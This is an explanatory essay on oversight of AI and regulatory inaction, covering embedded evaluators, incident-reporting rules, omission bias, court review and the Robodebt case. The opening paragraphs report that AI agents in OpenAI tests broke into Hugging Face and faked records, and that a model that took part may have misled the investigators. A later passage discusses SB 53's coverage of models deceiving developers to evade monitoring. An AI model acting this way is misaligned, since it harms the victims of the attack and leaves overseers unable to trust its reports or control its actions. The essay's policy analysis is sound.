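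The agreed scope left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the company ran its own investigation and what it planned to fix. It also excluded the agents' use of message boards during training, which began in May. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did in July, but not judge whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped the tests after the earlier warnings. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they had noted.

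The three investigators also had limited time. Even if all of them worked on all six days, each would have had about 72 transcripts to read per day, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Another company's model would have been safer, though OpenAI might not have wanted to share the transcripts with a competitor.

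### Evaluators who stay

In October Anthropic announced a longer-term arrangement with METR. Six METR staff would get company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them. Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's reports. It can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and model designs, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

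METR's first big report after the announcement tested how this works in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, but thought the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, which is much broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The work began before the announcement, which may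 explain the difference.

Seeing a private version of Anthropic's August risk report still helped the evaluators question the company's judgment. They agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). An outsider with only the public version would have had much less basis for disagreeing.

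In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can act as a real check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and its social ties to AI companies would disqualify an ordinary auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic published the terms, but the terms don't address the point about withdrawing access. Anthropic compared the METR team to a bank examiner, but the team lacks an examiner's legal right to be there.

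The objection about independence matters most when METR reaches a conclusion that suits Anthropic. METR's statements about the redactions and the warning threshold did not suit the company, so they are easier to trust. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). If a second team can repeat a test and get the same result, readers depend less on the first team's independence.

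OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Having four evaluators makes it harder for one team friendly to OpenAI to decide the verdict. But if none of the four scopes covers how managers respond to warnings, the main gap in the August investigation will remain.

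Embedded evaluators could also help review past government decisions, because a company keeps its own copies of the letters and test results it exchanged with officials. An evaluator who could read Anthropic's messages from 12 June might establish what the government told the company, but not what officials said among themselves.

### Duties to report incidents

A company can't withdraw from a legal duty so easily. Three sets of rules require reports of AI incidents, but only the US road safety regulator publishes individual cases.

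| | EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | NHTSA's crash-reporting order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | The model's provider, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Makers and operators of self-driving and driver-assistance systems, to NHTSA |
| What | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone | Crashes within 30 seconds of the system being on, if they meet a severity test |
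| How fast | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for some minor ones involving self-driving cars |
| Can outside researchers see it? | No general right of access | No; the state must publish anonymous totals each year from 2027 | Yes, case by case, with redactions |

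The EU duty in the table has applied since August 2025. Under a separate duty in the Act, makers of high-risk systems, such as some medical AI, must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if it may have caused a death. The EU has been delaying the start of its rules for high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The NHTSA deadlines are from the version of its order that took effect in June 2025.

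All these deadlines depend on when the company finds out, so a company that monitors its systems badly gets more time to report. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended, so a 15-day deadline would have expired three weeks after the attack ended.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 covered the attack. Most of its categories require death or injury. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this category covers OpenAI's agents, which faked records during a test that was not designed to provoke deception. In Europe, the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is debatable whether the duty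 extends to a prototype that OpenAI never put on the market.

NHTSA's order is the most useful of the three for a retrospective because a researcher can link a crash to a particular car and date, but it lacks the number of miles driven with the system on. California's annual totals won't let anyone link an incident to a particular model or to a decision by a regulator. They could show only whether reports are becoming more common.

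### Ways to share evidence without publishing it

Secret evidence can still be open to some reviewers. Which arrangement works best depends on the question.

In a secure data room, approved researchers analyse confidential records on a controlled computer and take away only results that staff have checked. The US Census Bureau already does this with data on people and businesses. A data room suits questions about rates, such as how often Teslas crash per mile with Autopilot on, and might have let outside statisticians find the missing mileage in Tesla's data without a lawsuit. But staff often block results based on a handful of cases, because these could identify a person or company. This makes data rooms less suitable for studying rare AI disasters, which may provide only a handful of cases.

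Since late 2025, researchers vetted by EU regulators have been able to request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A similar right for AI models would let researchers choose their own questions, which the investigators at OpenAI could do only within limits. It would not give researchers access to a government's own files.

A reviewer needs a security clearance to read the classified evidence. A small cleared panel could read CAISI's test results and find out when officials first saw them, what they believed about the Fable 5 bypass and whether anyone suggested a narrower measure. The judge in the Protect Democracy case could also read the 60 pages in private, but only to decide whether the government may withhold them, not whether it made good decisions. But the public would have to trust the panel's verdict, and the government it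 is judging controls the clearances. Including someone who opposed the decision and someone who supported it would help.

The panel could also state whether redactions affected its conclusions, as METR does. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot study of four AI companies, states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. For the November report on Anthropic, METR said that most of its best evidence was missing, so a reader can reasonably put more trust in the pilot study's report.

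Delayed publication works when the evidence becomes less dangerous over time. Anthropic had blocked Amazon's technique by July and released a newer model in September, so much of what an attacker could have learned from CAISI's June tests may already be out of date. Officials could release the results once they had checked that the technique didn't work on other models. This would let outsiders judge whether the evidence had supported the suspension, but too late to help anyone who lost access in June. The authority should set the release date when it makes the decision, because later it can always find a reason to wait.

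A long delay also gives officials time to rewrite the record. To show that they haven't, the authority can use a hash function to turn the file into a short string of characters, and publish that string on the day of the decision. Changing even one word of the file would change the string, and there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same string. When the authority finally releases the file, anyone can hash it again and check that the strings match. The authority should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, so that nobody can work out the contents by testing guesses. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the string was published, but officials could still have left things out of it.

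## Who answers for a choice not to act?

Good records let a reviewer judge a decision, but officials have little reason to care about the reviewer's judgment unless someone can blame them, overrule them or make them reconsider. People tend to blame a harmful choice not to act less than an equally harmful action, and courts are more reluctant to review choices not to act.

### Why doing nothing attracts less blame

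Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from inaction as less bad than the same harm from an action. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) tested for it with a story about John, a tennis player whose opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In one version, John recommends the dressing. In another, the opponent orders it himself and John, who wants him to fall ill, says nothing. Of 57 students, 65% rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation. In a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or keeps quiet, 68% made the same distinction.

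Many of the students said John's silence had not really caused the illness, because his opponent chose the dressing. A regulator that takes no action against a harmful product can nearly always offer a similar excuse, since a company built the product and decided to sell it.

In another experiment, 48 people rated treating and not treating an infection that had a 20% chance of causing brain damage. The treatment would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage. In 13% of the comparisons, people rated doing nothing above the safer treatment. With the two risks swapped, people preferred the more dangerous treatment in only 2%. The bias toward doing nothing did not depend significantly on whether people imagined themselves as a doctor, a patient or a public health official. Still, people usually preferred the safer option, so the bias may matter mostly in close cases.

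*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) replicated the first experiment's result with 313 people, each of whom saw only one version of each story and so could not compare them. They still judged the action more harshly than the omission, by a little under half a standard deviation. The gap may be smaller for regulators than for bystanders. *Social roles and the moral judgment of acts and omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) found that people distinguished less between acts and omissions when the person they were judging had a high-responsibility role.

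Some leniency towards inaction is sensible. An agency with fifty investigators fails to investigate thousands of things every day, mostly because nobody has the time. But an official who has studied a specific risk and decided to leave it alone deserves the same scrutiny as one who decided to act.

### Too strict or too lenient?

In drug regulation, omission bias favours keeping products off the market. A new drug stays off sale until the FDA approves it, so approval is the action and delay is the omission. (A harmful approval is therefore an error of commission in this field, although writers on other kinds of oversight often call a wrongful clearance an error of omission.)

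Critics have argued for decades that this makes the FDA too cautious. The victims of a dangerous drug it approves can be identified and can appear on television, but nobody knows which patients would have lived if it hadn't delayed a good one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* adds that a harmful approval tends to get corrected because doctors notice the injuries, while a wrongful refusal does not.

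Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, put the argument in a simple form. Suppose a drug saves a share *i* of patients and kills a share *r*. A regulator who gives deaths from the drug a weight of *w* should approve it if:

*i* > *w* × *r*

Suppose a death that a drug causes counts *w* times as much as a death it prevents. If *w* is 1.5, a drug that saves 15% of patients and kills 10% is on the borderline. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would set *w* at 1, which makes the drug clearly worth having, because 5 more patients in every 100 survive. They think the FDA gives too much weight to harmful approvals, partly to avoid blame.

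The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes an estimate that a half-year delay in approving pandemic vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars. But the FDA has also become much faster. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that its median time to approve a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003, after Congress let it charge companies fees and it accepted target dates for its reviews.

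The FDA is not too strict about every disease. A drug trial normally has to limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which limit would do the least expected harm, given how deadly each disease is. The best limit was 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which had no existing therapy in their analysis, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual standard is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

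Other economists argue that agencies under pressure from industry do too little. The best-known explanation is capture, in which regulators serve companies in return for money or future jobs. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, proposed a mechanism that needs no corruption. A company usually knows more than its regulator about whether a decision was right. If the company publicises mistakenly tough decisions but stays quiet about mistakenly generous ones, an official who doubts their own judgment can protect their reputation by being generous.

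Leaver tested the two explanations on the state commissions that set US electricity prices. When a utility's costs fall, its commission should open a review and cut prices, which the utility won't like. If companies capture commissioners who stay a long time, longer terms should lead to fewer reviews, but if commissioners fear criticism because they will soon need another job, they should lead to more. Leaver found that moving from five-year to six-year terms raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average, and by 12 for utilities with the lowest operating costs.

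An extra year was also associated with a price cut of 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour. Leaver values this at about $20 a year per household, but that assumes a household uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times what a typical American household uses. A saving of about $7 is more realistic.

Both arguments about regulators can be right, because they describe different situations. Let *a* be the chance that a wrongful clearance comes to light, and *b* the chance that a wrongful intervention does. An official who cares only about visible mistakes will intervene when the probability of harm exceeds:

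*bC* / (*bC* + *aH*)

As before, *C* is the loss from a wrongful intervention and *H* the loss from a wrongful clearance. With *C* = 1 and *H* = 99, the right threshold is 1%, but the official's own threshold can be very different:

| Situation | *a* | *b* | Official's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both mistakes always come to light | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Injuries are public, and nobody misses a blocked product | 80% | 2% | About 0.025% |
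| Harm is private, and the company fights every restriction | 5% | 100% | About 17% |

The second row resembles drug approval as its critics see it, and may also fit a new robotaxi service that needs a permit. The third row is closer to a chatbot that harms people in private conversations. Most AI products need no approval before they go on sale, so they stay on sale if the regulator does nothing. Omission bias and fear of the company both push their regulators towards inaction.

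### What courts can do

American courts rarely make an agency enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to stop states from executing people with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such refusals. The justices reasoned that an agency knows best how to use its limited staff, and that declining to act does not usually coerce anyone.

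Congress can overcome the presumption by giving an agency clear instructions about when to enforce. The Court left open what happens if an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it abandons its legal duties. But ordinary closures are well protected from review. In 1988 a federal appeals court refused to review NHTSA's decision not to reopen an inquiry into Ford transmissions. Someone who thinks the agency wrongly rejected a petition about Tesla would face the same obstacle.

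In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), conservation groups complained that the government had failed to protect federal land from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court ruled that judges can compel an agency to act only when it has failed to take a specific step that the law requires. For example, the law requires NHTSA to grant or deny a defect petition within 120 days. A court could order it to make an overdue decision, but could not tell it what to decide. A general duty to protect the public from unsafe AI would probably be too vague for a court to enforce.

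Article 265 of the EU's main treaty allows governments, EU institutions and sometimes private parties to sue an EU body for unlawfully failing to act. The claimant must first call on the body to act. If the body does not state its position within two months, the claimant has two more months to sue. Sweden won such a case in 2015 because the European Commission had missed a legal deadline for defining which chemicals disrupt hormones.

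The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so Article 265, which covers claims for failure to act, could apply to it. But a clear refusal normally counts as a position, which ends the claim, and the claimant then has to challenge the refusal separately. A private claimant would also have to show that the Commission owed them a decision, which would be hard for someone complaining about another company's model. The article does not cover national regulators, such as Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

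UK law appears to make it easier to challenge inaction on mergers. Chisholm and Heideman argue that a complainant can probably appeal when the CMA decides not to investigate a merger, because the law explicitly treats a failure to decide as a decision. They also argue that the CMA cannot decline to investigate a merger merely because it has other priorities, although it can do so in cases about cartels or abuse of market power. By 2017, nobody had brought such an appeal.

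One reason is that complainants don't find out in time. The deadline for an appeal is four weeks from the day they learn of the decision, but the CMA's practice was only to acknowledge a complaint. After months of silence, a complainant couldn't tell whether the CMA had dropped the matter or was quietly preparing an investigation. Even a successful appeal would normally just return the decision to the CMA. The Delo case also showed that a complainant has much less chance against an authority with broad discretion over what to investigate.

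### When refusing to enforce counts as a rule

Congress has its own way to challenge some choices not to enforce a rule. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most capable AI models. (Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves.) Most companies had to comply from 15 May. On 13 May, under a new president, the department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule and had told officials not to enforce it.

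Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO whether this announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to use a fast procedure to reject it. Commerce replied that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion, and that nothing was final.

GAO accepted half of this argument in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The planned rescission was not final, because Commerce had not taken the formal steps to repeal the rule. But its order not to enforce the existing rule was final and applied to everyone, so the announcement was itself a rule, and Commerce should have sent it to Congress.

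The GAO distinguished this from earlier cases in which agencies had only changed their priorities. For example, when the Education Department gave student borrowers a year without penalties for missed payments, the borrowers still owed the money. Commerce had acted as though the licence requirements no longer existed. It had also told the GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made it hard to argue that the decision didn't affect anyone outside government.

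The GAO's reasoning is convincing, but its opinion has little practical effect. It was published on 12 May 2026, almost a year after the announcement. The GAO cannot force Commerce to comply, and the law largely bars courts from hearing such disputes. If Congress voted to reject the policy, the president could veto the resolution. The opinion also applies only to general policies. If Commerce had left the rule alone and quietly declined to bring cases one by one, it would have had nothing to send to Congress.

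The GAO did not consider whether abandoning the rule was wise. To judge that, a reviewer would need to know which exported chips and models the rule would have stopped, who used them, and what American companies gained from the sales.

### Robodebt and the decision not to investigate

Auditors and public inquiries can examine questions that courts do not, but they can miss things too. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme automatically demanded repayment of welfare benefits. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, to spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year, although benefits depended on what the person had earned each fortnight.

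Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The Robodebt system would assume they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had no work, and could demand money they did not owe. The government wrongly took about A$721 million from around 400,000 people, according to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*.

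The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government departments, investigated the scheme in 2017. The Ombudsman's report recommended improvements but did not settle whether the scheme was lawful, and officials later cited the report in the scheme's defence. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, concluded that the scheme was unlawful and that officials had misled the Ombudsman. Being misled excuses part of the Ombudsman's failure, but the question of lawfulness was obvious, and the debts continued for more than two years after the Ombudsman left it unanswered.

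The Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which had opened only days earlier. Eleven months later, the NACC announced that it would not investigate. The former judge Alan Robertson later examined this choice for the NACC's Inspector. In his summary, the main reason was that an investigation would not add value in the public interest (Robertson (2025), in *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*). According to The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals* (2024), the NACC thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, and that repeated investigations could be oppressive and reach inconsistent results.

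These reasons sound sensible, and in most countries the matter would probably have ended there. But under Australian law the NACC has its own Inspector, Gail Furness, who can investigate misconduct and maladministration at the agency. The Nightly's *Robodebt* reports 1,164 complaints about the decision. So many people complained partly because Robodebt's victims knew they were victims. People harmed by an AI system that no one has examined may not know it, so they are less likely to complain.

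Furness's review was mainly about process. The NACC's head, Paul Brereton, had declared that he knew one of the six people well but stayed involved in the matter. Furness found that this was a mistake of law or fact amounting to "officer misconduct", according to LSJ's *NACC decision not to investigate Robodebt to be reconsidered*. She did not order an investigation. She recommended that an appropriate person make the decision again, and the NACC agreed, as the Australian Attorney-General's *Report of the Inspector of the National Anti-Corruption Commission* records.

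In February 2025 Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, decided that the NACC should investigate after all. Its investigators heard from more than 40 witnesses. In March 2026 the NACC announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared the other four (NACC, 2026). According to its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), one of the two, Mark Withnell, misled officials who were preparing the original proposal for the Cabinet in 2015, and the other, Serena Wilson, misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

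The NACC's original decision not to investigate now looks wrong by the outcome standard. Its prediction about new evidence could still have been correct, because a finding of corruption can rest largely on evidence from an earlier inquiry. If so, the mistake was to treat new evidence as the main test. Nobody had yet decided whether the known conduct was corrupt, and an investigation could settle that without new evidence.

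Many people remained dissatisfied. The NACC had cleared one of the six, the former prime minister Scott Morrison (Monash Lens, *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*). The Greens complained that the scheme's "architects" had escaped (The Point, *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers*, 2026). The investigators made no formal recommendations (Information Age, *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*). By September 2026 a parliamentary committee was examining the NACC's performance, and the economist John Quiggin urged the committee to abolish or completely rebuild the agency (*The case for abolishing the NACC*, 2026).

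US departments have inspectors general, who can audit decisions from inside. On 11 February 2026, fifteen House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to examine the approval of 500,000 advanced AI chips for the United Arab Emirates. They cited reports that the Emirates' national security adviser had bought 49% of President Trump's cryptocurrency company a few months before the approval. House Oversight Democrats (2026) listed eight things to check, including whether officials had assessed the security risks beforehand, whether career experts were consulted and whether anyone had objected.

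These questions are also worth asking about a choice not to act. But an approval is easier to audit, because there are licences that someone had to approve. The lawmakers also could not make the inspector general take up the case, so a decision not to review the approval would have been another choice not to act.

### Reviews that cover only one kind of mistake

A government can actively review past decisions and still ignore choices not to act. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous president to make sure they did not rely on legal theories that unduly burden AI innovation. It also told the agency to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

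One of those orders concerned Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool invented specific details its users had not supplied, which could help those users deceive shoppers. The commissioners voted three to two to accept a settlement that banned Rytr from offering the review feature. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against it, argued that a tool with legitimate uses is not illegal merely because someone could misuse it. He became the agency's chairman in January 2025, and the FTC set the order aside that December.

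The reversal may have been right. The FTC had not shown that Rytr's customers posted false reviews, and the ban also stopped honest customers from using the tool to draft reviews of products they had bought. But the agency reversed itself mainly because it now thought the original complaint was too weak, not because it had learned what customers did with the tool. To evaluate either decision, a reviewer would want a sample of the reviews that customers generated, and would check how many they posted and whether those were true. The reviewer should be someone who had not voted on the case.

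The plan did not call for the FTC to look for AI cases that it had wrongly closed or never opened, and the agency does not appear to have published such a review. A two-way review would also have covered, for example, what happened to the complaint about Snap's My AI that the FTC sent to the Justice Department in January 2025.

One argument for starting with orders is that an FTC order typically binds a company for twenty years, whereas the agency can open a new case at any time. The FTC opened a new study of companion chatbots in September 2025. But the agency can't make up for the harm a product did while no one was investigating it, and it won't know which closed files to reopen unless it checks some of them.

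Suppose an agency has intervened 100 times and closed 900 files, and a tenth of each were mistakes. A review of only the interventions can find the 10 wrongful ones but will miss all 90 wrongful closures. Officials also learn that only their interventions can get them into trouble. In the formula above, *b* rises while *a* stays the same, so officials will demand stronger evidence before they intervene.

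### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to give written reasons. Chisholm and Heideman propose that the CMA tell complainants promptly when it decides not to investigate a merger, and briefly explain why. They report that the CMA received no more than a few dozen merger complaints a year. At two hours each, 36 replies would take one official about two working weeks.

They oppose publishing every such decision, because the CMA considers many deals and often knows too little about the harmless ones to give useful reasons. Publicity can also damage a company that did nothing wrong. But if only complainants receive reasons, nobody learns why an authority left a product alone when there was no complaint. In those cases, the authority could keep its reasons on file for a later reviewer to sample.

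A duty to give reasons can also lead officials to give less honest ones. An American agency that says it lacks the legal power to act may invite a lawsuit, but one that cites its priorities is much safer, so officials will learn to cite priorities. EU competition law reduces this problem. The European Commission may reject a complaint because it has more important cases, but it must explain why, and a court can check the explanation.

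An outside body can go further than a duty to give reasons, as the NACC's Inspector did. The Inspector also respected the agency's independence by sending the decision back to someone new instead of ordering a particular result. But an outside body needs good information, and the Royal Commission recommended that heads of government departments be legally required to help the Ombudsman's investigations. Without such a duty, an overseer can produce a reassuring report that makes a harmful scheme harder to stop. Each extra layer of review also takes time. The six people, including the four who had not been corrupt, waited more than two and a half years for a result.

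A deadline for reconsidering would have helped with the first Autopilot inquiry. When NHTSA closed the file in January 2017, it promised to monitor the issue, but it did not open its next Autopilot inquiry until August 2021. If the closing report had set a review for January 2018, someone would at least have had to ask whether Tesla's new warnings worked.

Automatic reviews could easily become a formality. An agency that closes 600 files a year would need 300 working days to review each one for half a day. Limiting the reviews to 60 high-stakes files would reduce this to 30 days. The agency could also name events that would trigger an earlier review, such as a second death in similar circumstances. Companies would reasonably object to permanent uncertainty, so the agency should normally need new evidence to reopen a case.

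Deciding whether to blame the official or the institution is harder. If the threshold for stopping a system is a 1% chance of serious harm, an official is right to clear 100 systems that each have a 0.5% chance, but there is a 39% chance that at least one of them will cause serious harm. An official whose career depends on avoiding that outcome will stop too many systems, and hindsight bias makes this worse. An official who mostly fears public criticism from a company will stop too few.

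Officials should therefore answer personally for things they control, such as lying, hiding a conflict of interest or ignoring a warning. The NACC's two findings were of this kind, since both people had deliberately misled others. The agency and its leaders should answer for its overall error rate, including wrongful closures. The Greens' complaint about Robodebt shows the weakness of this division, because senior people can escape blame for a disastrous policy if nobody can prove they lied. Leaders may also have left before anyone measures the error rate, but if an agency publishes it every year and its head serves six or seven years, the same person will usually still be there to explain it. Leaver's results suggest that a longer term might also make that person less afraid of the companies.
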